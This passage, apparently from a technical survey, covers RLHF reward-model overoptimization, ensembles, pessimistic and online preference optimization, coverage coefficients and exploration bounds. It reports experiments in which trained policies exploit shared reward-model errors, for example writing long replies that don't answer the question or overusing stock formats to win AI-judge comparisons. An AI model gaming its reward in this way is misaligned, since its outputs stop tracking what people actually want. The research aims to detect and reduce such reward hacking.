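A developer without a gold model can train several reward models on the same data and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much protection this gives in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each one five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to their source.

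The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on test data similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses from a policy, they chose different ones more than half the time on Reddit summaries and the assistant task, at every model size. Reinforcement learning against one of the models increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

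An ensemble of reward models is a small sample from the confidence set in the proofs. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five models by taking their mean, their median, or their mean minus their standard deviation, and each method gave more robust policies than a single reward model. Taking the minimum, which is closest to the worst-case rule in the theorems, worked less well. They also had to add a regularization term that keeps the scores for each pair of responses near zero. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, and a minimum over models with different levels is meaningless.

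Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's early test, which trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, may have understated overoptimization because both models had the same pretraining data.

Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all five members were wrong in the same way. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Averaging can't remove an error that all members share, and neither can a penalty based on their standard deviation, which is small when they agree. In the terms of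 the proofs, the true reward lies outside the range that the ensemble spans, much as a missing feature gives a learner false confidence. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly argue that the uncertainty sets of Zhu and colleagues account for having a finite number of comparisons, but not for what the model's pretraining lets it represent.

This finding was less favorable to ensembles than concurrent work by Coste and colleagues, who used synthetic labels and concluded that ensembles effectively reduce the problem. Later research has concentrated on reducing the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on combining specialized reward models, reviews methods that put several output layers on one shared network, give each member its own small set of extra weights, or average the weights of several reward models into one. Members that share a network also share whatever it fails to represent,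 so these designs are weakest against the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues describe.

### Pessimistic training on real preference data

Researchers have mostly tested the pessimistic algorithms themselves by training on existing preference datasets and then using a strong language model to compare the policy's answers with a baseline's. In the gold-reward design, by contrast, the same model labels the data and grades the policy. When the labeller and the grader differ, a falling win rate can also reflect a difference in how they judge answers.

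Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summarization, starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and using GPT-4o as the grader. The table shows win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three runs. One epoch is one pass through the data.

| Beta | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
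| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting for DPO, a beta of 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the error. Pessimism improves robustness, since DPO collapses when the penalty is weak or training runs long and χPO mostly doesn't. Comparing the methods at the same settings favors χPO, because the same beta penalizes it more heavily. A fairer comparison uses each method's best setting, where the difference is 0.7 points. So the experiment shows no loss of quality from pessimism, but also no clear gain for a developer who already knows good settings for DPO.

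χPO's win rate still fell by eight points between the second and fourth epochs at the larger beta. Its theorem doesn't exclude this, because its assumptions fail here: the summarization data dates from 2020 and Pythia from 2023, so the starting model can't have written the responses.

Barla and colleagues tested their ensemble method, PEPO, on larger models: Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yi with 34 billion. They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written. They measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which an AI judge compares answers. For every model, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped. PEPO's stayed higher throughout training, with the largest advantage on Yi and Llama, the two strongest starting models. PEPO also beat χPO and a variant of DPO that adds ordinary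 training on the preferred responses. Barla and colleagues expect the gaps with these two methods to narrow if the starting model writes the data, since both rely on knowing where the responses came from.

PEPO slows down response generation. The exact method rejects responses on which the ensemble disagrees, so it is slowest on the prompts where the members differ most. A faster version combines the policies token by token, but it performed worse. On the Llama model, it won 67.8%, 65.4% and 65.3% of comparisons after one, two and three epochs, compared with 72.7%, 68.1% and 69.1% for the exact method. Barla and colleagues used the faster version for their large experiments.

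PEPO's ensemble members learn from different comparisons, but each is a small set of extra weights on the same pretrained model, so they could have the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. PEPO's good win rates don't rule this out, because an AI judge may overrate the same long or formulaic answers.

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that preferences follow a reward. Naive pessimism then fails because it guards against an unseen response that might beat every other, which gives nearly all policies the same low score. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider only rival policies whose responses are in the support of the data. Their algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against an opponent that repeatedly adjusts the preference model to disfavor the policy's current answers, within what the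 data allows. A simpler version, PRPO, uses a reward model.

The experiments compared P3O and PRPO with DPO and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, on summarization and on a helpful assistant, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Both baselines used settings chosen to give the best scores. They needed strong KL penalties to avoid overoptimization, and they leveled off at a lower quality than P3O and PRPO, whose quality didn't decline with further training. The KL penalty restrains every departure from the starting model, including those the data supports, so it prevents some improvements that a better-targeted penalty allows.

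A third baseline, Nash-EMA, uses a preference model without pessimism. It matched the new methods' win rates on the assistant task, but its answers were much longer and more idiosyncratic. Win rates from an AI judge can therefore fail to reveal the behavior these experiments are meant to detect.

### What pessimism gives up

Win rates against a baseline can't show how much improvement a pessimistic method missed, because they don't compare it with the best available policy. With a gold reward model, researchers could train another policy directly on the gold score and measure how far the pessimistic policy falls short of it.

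Barla and colleagues ran one experiment with a fully known reward, a bandit with three options whose average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1. When the starting policy had also produced the data, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. The researchers then changed the starting policy so that it mostly chose a worse option, while the data mostly contained the best one. PEPO still worked, but χPO treated the best option as highly uncertain because the starting policy rarely chose it, and so missed an improvement that the data supported well.

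In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove that this mismatch can hurt in both directions. In one three-option problem, the data covers the best option well but rarely includes a poor option. With probability at least about 10%, a chance label favoring the poor option leads DPO to a policy at least 0.15 worse than the best in its class, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. χPO fails in the same way for any beta up to 1/3, though this problem falls outside the conditions of its theorem.

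In the other problem, the starting model is already the best policy in its class, but the data rarely includes the option that makes it good. A single unlucky label against that option can make DPO, χPO and several other methods move away from it and end up more than 0.1 worse than the starting model, again with a probability of at least about 10%. Standard pessimism doesn't prevent this, because the data doesn't cover that option well.

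The method combines two remedies. A weighted penalty lets the policy move far from the starting model where data is plentiful. The labels also change during training so that unreliable comparisons gradually lose influence, which preserves the starting model's behavior on those comparisons. The combination beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, which both use an AI judge.

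Rashidinejad and Tian also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known correct answers, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Training with DPO or a related method, SimPO, sometimes lowered this score sharply, while their own method kept or improved it. A judge model's ratings of responses to prompts like those used in training would not reveal this drop.

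## Measurements of how far real training moves from its data

For best-of-N sampling, the coverage coefficient C follows directly from N, and it was about 30,000 in the largest experiment by Gao and colleagues. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so estimates start from the KL divergence, which developers often track during training. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio that C averages, and an average of ratios is never smaller than the exponential of their average logarithm, so

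C(pi) ≥ exp(KL divergence of pi from pi_ref)

A KL divergence of 5 means C is at least 148, and a KL divergence of 25 means C is at least 7 × 10^10.

### Two estimates of the density ratio

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that the average density ratio between the policy and its starting model exceeds exp(25) during RLHF training. They cite a chart from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is Anthropic's account of its early RLHF models.

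That chart plots the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, not against density ratios. Ye and colleagues presumably took a point where the square root was about 5. By the inequality above, exp(25) is then a lower bound on the average ratio, which could be much larger. Bai and colleagues say only that the KL divergence was typically below 100. They used a KL penalty of 0.001 per unit, so even a divergence of 100 lowered the policy's reward by only 0.1 points.

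Coverage also depends on which models wrote the responses in the data, while the chart measures each policy's distance from its own starting model. Models with 52 billion parameters wrote nearly all of Anthropic's data, and most of the curves in the chart are for smaller policies. For a 52-billion-parameter policy, the distance from the data is close to the distance from the starting model. The starting model wrote the responses in about 61% of the comparisons in the main dataset, and the rest mostly came from best-of-16 sampling. Best-of-16 sampling produces any response at most 16 times as often as the model alone, so it could lower C by a factor of at most about 7. If this policy also reached a KL divergence of 25, C would still be above 10^10.

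For their other estimate, Ye and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google to write responses for training a 2-billion-parameter one. Over 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two was 456.4, and the exponential of that is about 10^198. This is the gap between two separate models, so it doesn't measure how far training moves a policy. If the average is over the smaller model's responses, the data barely covers that model even before training starts. If it is over the larger model's responses, it instead measures how well the smaller model covers the larger one.

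Ye and colleagues conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings. But the coefficient in their theorem, like the one Zhan and colleagues use, is a ratio of errors within the assumed class. That ratio can be small even when density ratios are huge.

### How small changes per token add up

A small change in behavior can produce a huge ratio. Suppose training makes each token that the policy writes 5% more likely, for example by raising its probability from 60% to 63%. The ratio for a whole response is then 1.05 raised to the number of tokens. The last column of the table gives the simplified penalty √(C/n) from the pessimism proofs, for n = 100,000 comparisons.

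| Response length in tokens | Ratio for the whole response | Simplified penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 130 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 4 × 10^10 | 630 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^8 |

If rewards run from 0 to 1, the penalty passes 1 at about 236 tokens, making the bound uninformative. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 for 500-token responses would take about 4 × 10^12 comparisons. That is nearly three million times the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected, as listed in *Llama 2* (2023), the company's report on its chat models of that year.

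Real training changes the probabilities of some tokens much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More than 83% of token positions showed almost no change with one training method, and more than 98% with another. In a 500-token response, the remaining 17% and 2% would be 85 and 10 tokens. If 10 tokens become twice as likely and the rest stay the same, the whole response becomes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. If 85 tokens do, it becomes about 4 × 10^25 times as likely. The size of C therefore depends heavily on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning moved models much less from their starting point than supervised training on mathematical reasoning did. Both results come from training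 with checkable rewards, so they may not carry over to preference data.

### Why training can work at ratios this large

Bai and colleagues' models improved despite these ratios. Crowdworkers preferred the best of them to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warn against reading too much into that comparison. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained on a fixed dataset beat its starting model in 88% of comparisons, as judged by the same preference model that had labelled the data. The weakest of the three KL penalties they tried gave the best result.

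This is consistent with the theorems, which bound only the worst case and can still be informative about nearer comparators. Bai and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that their best models did as well as or slightly better than best-of-64 sampling from the starting model. That sampling policy has a C of only about 32, and its simplified penalty is 0.02 with 100,000 comparisons. If the estimate is right, a policy close to the data could have achieved much of the improvement, and much of the distance that reinforcement learning covered may have added little quality.

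The average ratio can also exaggerate how badly the data covers a policy. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes the coverage profile, the share of a policy's responses whose ratio is at least N. Suppose a policy copies the reference model on 99% of prompts, and on the other 1% gives a response that the reference model would give one time in 10^30. Its average ratio C is about 10^28, but only 1% of its responses have a large ratio. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, ignoring those prompts changes the policy's average reward by at most 0.01, and the data covers the rest of the policy perfectly.

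Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed the same. Whether this holds for RLHF depends on how the ratios are spread over responses, and Bai and colleagues' chart gives only averages. Averages give little information about that spread. Under an inequality that Chen and colleagues prove, a KL divergence of 25 limits the share of badly covered responses only when N is above about 2 × 10^11. In the example with a 5% change per token, nearly every long response has a huge ratio, so the coverage profile would be bad too.

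Another possible explanation is feature coverage. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's smaller policies, which learned from a reward model fitted to responses by much larger models, even though Bai and colleagues had expected the smaller policies' unfamiliar responses to cause trouble. Some of these policies were more than fifty times smaller than the models that produced the responses.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta trained on successive batches of preference data. The researchers tested each reward model on every batch, including batches collected after it was trained. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Annotators in these comparisons judged responses to existing conversations.

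| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model was much less accurate on later batches than on those it had trained on. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%. Accuracy should have held up better if the reward were a simple function of features that the early data already measured. But the prompts and the models writing the responses also changed from batch to batch, so the drop isn't purely a failure to generalize to new responses. Accuracy also depends on how close the two responses are in quality. One of the Llama 2 reward models was right on 81%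 of the pairs where annotators found one response significantly better, and on 55% where they saw almost no difference.

Third, human preferences may be easier than the worst case. The lower bounds rely on rewards that differ exactly where the data provides no information, whereas the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers were not chosen to be difficult. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They expect this while a policy is still close to its starting point, because a small change in the policy affects the reward in proportion to its size and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of its size.

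However, the score in that relationship comes from the reward model. When Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from different stages of training, quality rose by much less than the score predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies to conversations written by other models, while in the human tests the snapshots also wrote the earlier turns.

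Feature coverage and easy preferences are hard to tell apart because in both cases the judged responses are informative about the unjudged ones. Feature coverage more specifically implies that training should fail in directions the comparisons don't measure. Testing this would require a known feature map and policies that move equally far from the data in measured and unmeasured directions.

Repeated data collection can't be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues got a large improvement from a fixed dataset, and Anthropic's models had improved before the company collected comparisons of their responses.

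### Preference data collected in rounds

Collecting comparisons on newer models' responses changes the denominator of C as well as enlarging the dataset. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) call the practice at Anthropic and Meta hybrid learning because both developers combined existing data with new rounds of comparisons.

Anthropic first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from its starting model, then 52,000 using best-of-N sampling, and finally 22,000 of responses from RLHF models. It updated the RLHF models roughly weekly for about five weeks, and deployed several versions at once because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied. The final reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on the first set to 70% on the second and 67% on the third, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign that better responses are harder to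 tell apart.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with the last set. But these models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, and Bai and colleagues note that the crowdworkers had probably improved. They therefore trained two policies with identical settings, one on 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and the other on the same number drawn equally from the three sets. Crowdworkers preferred the second, so the source of the responses mattered even with the amount of data fixed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the RLHF responses from that of best-of-N sampling, and the changing pool of crowdworkers may still have contributed.

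Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2, and collected new comparisons on the latest version to keep the reward model accurate for it. Meta trained the third version only on samples from the second, which made it worse at writing rhyming poems, and fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. As scored by Meta's own reward models, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third version. We can't tell how much of the progress came from better coverage, because the reward model, the prompts and, after the fourth version, the training algorithm also changed, among other things.

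The *CharacterFlywheel* models went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested the last eight on randomly chosen groups of users, and seven increased engagement. Randomization shows that a new version caused the increase, but not which change in that version was responsible. Two versions, for instance, introduced or extended image generation. Nie and colleagues also note that model updates did not account for all of the cumulative growth in engagement.

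The twelfth version was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Among users, one measure of engagement didn't change and another fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving into regions where the reward model was unreliable, and they now try to keep such win rates below 65%. This limits how far the policy moves in each round, although they measure the distance by the reward model's score and not by probability ratios.

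They also trained two policies from the same starting checkpoint, changing only the prompts. One used prompts from conversations with the latest model, and the other used prompts from conversations with older versions. The policy trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement on one measure and 1.6% more on the other. The test used no new labels, so the result supports the importance of prompt coverage, which the definition of the coefficient C assumes.

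Some developers train without collecting new comparisons. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and scores fresh responses with an open reward model that other developers built. This training is offline in the theorists' sense, and its coverage depends on the data used to train that reward model.

For many commercial models, outsiders can't make even a rough estimate of C because they don't know which models wrote the responses. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found some information on how OpenAI chose and filtered the prompts for InstructGPT, but nothing further for GPT-4.

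## Theory and experiments on collecting new comparisons during training

With a fixed dataset, the coverage coefficient of a good policy never changes. If the learner collects new comparisons on responses from its current policy, the denominator of the coefficient changes with each batch. When an early batch moves the policy towards better responses, later batches contain more of them. Anthropic and Meta already collect preference data in rounds. Kim and colleagues have proved how many comparisons this can save.

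### How each round improves the next

Kim and colleagues assume that every policy is the starting policy reweighted according to known features of the responses. The target is again the policy that maximizes true reward minus a KL penalty. Its coverage coefficient, C(r), is at most e^(2r), where r is the distance between the target's weights and the current policy's, so a policy closer to the target tends to cover it better.

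Their algorithm is an online version of DPO. In each round, the current policy writes n pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and the learner fits the next policy to the new pairs alone. Let R be the largest distance that the policy class allows, and let the strength of the KL penalty be 1/R. The bound for one round then has the form

(distance after the round)² ≤ constant × R² × C(r) / n

The table applies this formula with the constant set to 1 and C(r) = e^(2r). The starting coefficient is 1,000, which makes R about 3.45, and each round has 10,000 comparisons.

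| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 8.9 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 1.08 | 0.036 |

The first round uses poorly matched data, but it brings the policy close enough for the coefficient to drop from 1,000 to about 9. After the third round, coverage is almost perfect and only larger batches help. The four rounds use 40,000 comparisons in total. If the starting policy generated all of those pairs, the same formula would give a distance of 0.55, and reaching 0.036 would take about 9 million pairs.

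Corollary 3.3 of Kim and colleagues compares how much preference data offline and online learners need to reach a distance of ε. Every offline learner needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Online DPO needs about C × ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the offline figure is 10 million. For online DPO, the coverage term, C × ln(R/ε), is only about 5,800, but the precision term, R²/ε², is at least 119,000. Online DPO therefore needs about 80 times fewer comparisons.

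These figures omit large constants. With ten features and rounds that each halve the distance, the theorem requires batches of more than a million times C. The proof also assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The batch needed to shrink the distance r by a fixed proportion grows with C(r)/r². That ratio is 84 at the start of the example, 7 when r is 1, and about 10,000 when r is 0.01. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more data early, when coverage is bad, and late, when the learner needs precision.

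The KL penalty should also stay tied to the starting model. Some methods instead penalize distance from the previous round's policy, so the effect of the reward builds up over rounds. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and the penalty strength is 1. After one round, the policy gives the better response 73% of the time, which is the target. After five rounds with the penalty tied to the previous policy, it does so 99.3% of the time, which raises average reward but nearly eliminates the other response.

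### Online and offline training compared

Kim and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks. In the first, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and a larger reward model labelled its responses. Online DPO ran for five rounds, and the offline version made five passes over the data from the first round. Across five runs, the online version kept improving, while the offline version leveled off early and sometimes got worse after the first pass.

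The second task was general chat. Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a reward model again provided the labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0%. Preference distillation trains on the reward model's preference probabilities instead of sampled labels. REBEL fits the policy to differences in reward and penalizes distance from the previous policy.

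| Method | Offline | Online, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | not run |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | not run |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

REBEL's performance declined after its third round, as expected from the argument about a moving reference point. A version that corrects for this movement was still improving in round five, when it reached 44.1%.

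Offline DPO gained 9.3 points and online DPO gained 13.5, so most of the improvement did not require new responses. The cause of the remaining gain is hard to identify because, in the summarization experiment, the online learner trained on five times as many distinct comparisons as the offline one, so more data may explain part of its advantage. A fairer test of coverage would give both learners the same number of labels, as Anthropic did when it compared two policies trained on 44,000 comparisons each.

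### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Many methods that practitioners call "online" sample from the current policy but collect no new labels. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare such methods with DPO in *The Importance of Online Data*.

They prove that DPO needs what they call global coverage, meaning that the starting model covers every policy. In their counterexample, there are three possible responses, and the starting model only gives two of them. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of both by 0.01 and the KL penalty has strength 0.1. Each then gets e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have, and the third response gets the remaining 10%. Because the starting model never gives the third response, the KL divergence from the starting model is infinite, even though the error on the data is tiny.

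A learner that samples from its own policy would generate the third response and be penalized for it. If the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, Song and colleagues show that the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/beta. The data then has to cover only the policies within that distance. They call this partial coverage, and it is weaker than global coverage but still demanding. With R = 1 and beta = 0.1, the limit is 20, and any policy at that distance has a coverage coefficient of at least e^20, or about 485 million. Song and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, doubt that a KL penalty is pessimistic enough to make covering only the best policy sufficient.

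HyPO is DPO with an added KL penalty, computed on freshly sampled, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. Sampling therefore kept the policy closer to its data, but a divergence of 49 still implies a coverage coefficient above 10^21.

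### Finding the first good response

New labels can help only once the policy produces outputs worth labelling. In the table of rounds above, the first batch had 10,000 comparisons, ten times the starting coefficient.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that learning may not start with fewer than about C samples if the learner explores passively, meaning it samples from its current policy without seeking out unusual responses. In their example, which has only two possible responses, online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable penalized reward for ½ × exp(1/(8 × beta)) rounds. That is 6 rounds for beta = 0.05, about 134,000 for beta = 0.01 and 36 billion for beta = 0.005.

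Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the starting model gives the better one once in 270,000 tries. With beta = 0.01, a policy that always gave the better response would have a penalized reward of about 0.87. But after 134,000 rounds of two responses each, there is a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared. Until it appears, every comparison is between two copies of the other response, so the labels are random and the policy does not change.

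Real tasks often have intermediate steps that this example lacks. Suppose a good answer needs two independent changes, each of which the starting model makes one time in 100, so that it makes both one time in 10,000. If judges prefer an answer with either change to an answer with neither, an online learner needs a few hundred samples to learn the first change and a few hundred more to learn the second. An offline learner could combine the changes only by assuming that their effects add up. But if an answer with just one change is worth nothing, like half of a proof, online sampling has no advantage until both changes appear in the same answer.

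A result on greedy online methods seems to contradict the need to wait. These methods maximize the fitted reward minus a KL penalty, with no adjustment for uncertainty. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) cites a proof by Wu and colleagues that the total penalized regret of such a method grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kang then considers the easier goal of having the reward model rank the best response first. On that measure, total regret stays below a fixed constant however long training runs. When the dataset is fixed before training, regret shrinks exponentially with the size of the dataset.

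The constants in Kang's online bound still depend on coverage. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of strength 0.1, one factor in the bound is e^80, or about 5 × 10^34. The proof also assumes that, under every reward function in the class, the best response the starting model can give beats the next best by a fixed margin. In Kang's simulation, the starting policy chooses uniformly among six responses, so the best one appears immediately and regret falls to nearly zero within 100 rounds. The simulation therefore doesn't test the hard case for passive exploration, in which the starting policy almost never gives the best response.

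### Exploring on purpose

Active exploration makes the policy try responses because it is uncertain about them. Xie and colleagues do this with a method called XPO, which adds one term to the DPO loss:

alpha × sum of log pi(response), over the reference model's responses so far

Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses the learner has already drawn from the reference model and leaves more for the rest. This works as optimism because, in a DPO policy that fits the rewards exactly, beta × log(pi/pi_ref) equals the response's reward minus the best penalized reward available for the prompt. Giving known responses less probability than their rewards justify therefore amounts to assuming that better responses exist among the rest. If that assumption is wrong, the next labels correct it.

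XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. Xie and colleagues found that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring, even when the reference model has good coverage.

The number of comparisons XPO needs grows with coverability, which is the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy in the class under the best possible sampling distribution. That distribution need not be the reference model. In the two-response example, sampling each response half the time covers every policy with a coefficient of at most 2, regardless of the reference model. For text, coverability could be as large as the number of possible responses, and it is small only if the policies in the class overlap a great deal. Xie and colleagues report that XPO matched passive methods with significantly less preference data in a proof-of-concept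 experiment.

Their regret bound also contains the factor e^(2 × reward range), which is about 22,000 for a range of 5. Huang and colleagues' offline bound has a similar factor, but *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) shows that online learners can avoid it. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, chooses responses so that the data required grows only polynomially with the range. Avoiding the exponential factor matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where judges' preferences are very one-sided.

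Kim and colleagues instead draw half of their samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they compute from the features before training so that the comparisons measure every feature direction reasonably well. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. However, the learner has to compute the distribution separately for each prompt, over all possible responses, and then obtain responses the starting model might never write.

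### Fewer labels, but no fewer samples

Even if exploration removes C from the number of labels, C may still affect another quantity, such as the number of model samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and model samples separately. In their framework, a learner finds out about a response only when a model generates it, and can then decide whether to request a label. Their labels are scores for single responses, but they say their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

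They prove that, unless a learner labels a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, the number of model samples is at least of order

min{C, exp(reward range / beta)}

Here C is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best penalized policy's probability to the starting model's. C can't exceed the exponential, because the KL penalty limits how much the best policy can raise any response's probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta = 0.1, the exponential is e^10, or about 22,000.

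The construction hides one good response that the starting model rarely gives. A learner could search for it by trying different policy weights, but with many features, only a tiny fraction of weight vectors make the response likely. The alternative is to sample from the starting model, which takes about C draws to find the response. Because the learner could search over weights, the formal theorem also has a term that grows exponentially with the number of features, but this term no longer matters when there are enough features.

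Using more samples and fewer labels can still save a lot of money. Generating a million 500-token responses takes 500 million tokens, which cost far less than a million human labels. But KL divergences reported for early RLHF models imply coefficients above 10^10, and at 10^10 the same search would take 5 trillion tokens.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of samples that grows polynomially with C. It has two phases:

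1. The learner draws many pairs of responses from the starting model for each prompt. It asks for labels only if the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier labels measured poorly. Each such label makes that direction better known, so the number of labels stays limited however many pairs the learner draws.
2. The learner fits reward weights to the labels and uses them to choose new responses to label. It draws from the starting model and accepts each response with a probability that increases with its estimated reward. Where the labels still say little about a response's features, it treats the estimated reward difference as zero.

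The first phase filters out uninformative comparisons. In the earlier example of answers that differ in their sources and worked examples, the learner would soon stop requesting comparisons between a plain answer and one with a source, and would keep drawing pairs until one offered new information. The rule in the second phase stops the learner from exploiting errors in unmeasured directions, so this exploration algorithm also includes a cautious step.

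Ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, and beta and target regret both equal to 0.1 would require about 10,000 labels, whether C is 1,000 or a million. The bound on samples is about C × 10^10, so the algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense. Foster and colleagues leave open whether this bound can be improved. Even after training, each answer takes up to about C draws, because the final policy accepts or rejects responses drawn from the starting model.

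### Why a better training objective is not enough

XPO needs few labels and draws responses directly from its trained policy, but Foster and colleagues prove that no method of its kind can be efficient in general. Their result covers learners that request labels only for responses drawn from policies in the class. This includes any method that picks its next policy by minimizing a loss, whatever the loss.

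The proof turns a hard logic problem into a training problem. Responses correspond to the clauses of a logical formula, and the hidden reward weights correspond to an assignment of true or false to its variables. Unless a policy's weights satisfy many clauses, the policy nearly always gives an empty response that carries no information. Finding a policy that gives informative responses therefore means solving the logic problem. If such problems take exponential time, as the widely believed but unproved Exponential Time Hypothesis states, no learner of this type can use few labels and also run in reasonable time on every problem.

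SpannerSampling avoids the problem because it filters the starting model's responses and does not need to find weights that make an informative response likely. The result concerns the worst case for policies with fixed features, so XPO may still work well on language models, where developers minimize such losses approximately.

Foster and colleagues also give a token-by-token algorithm that needs fewer samples under a stronger assumption. If the best policy at most doubles the probability of each token, the ratio for a 100-token response can still reach 2^100. The number of samples this algorithm needs depends instead on the single-token ratio, which is at most 2. The algorithm can return to any partial response and explore from there, so it doesn't need to reach that point by chance. It assumes that the best policy has a simple form at every token, which a simple reward for the whole response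 doesn't guarantee. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

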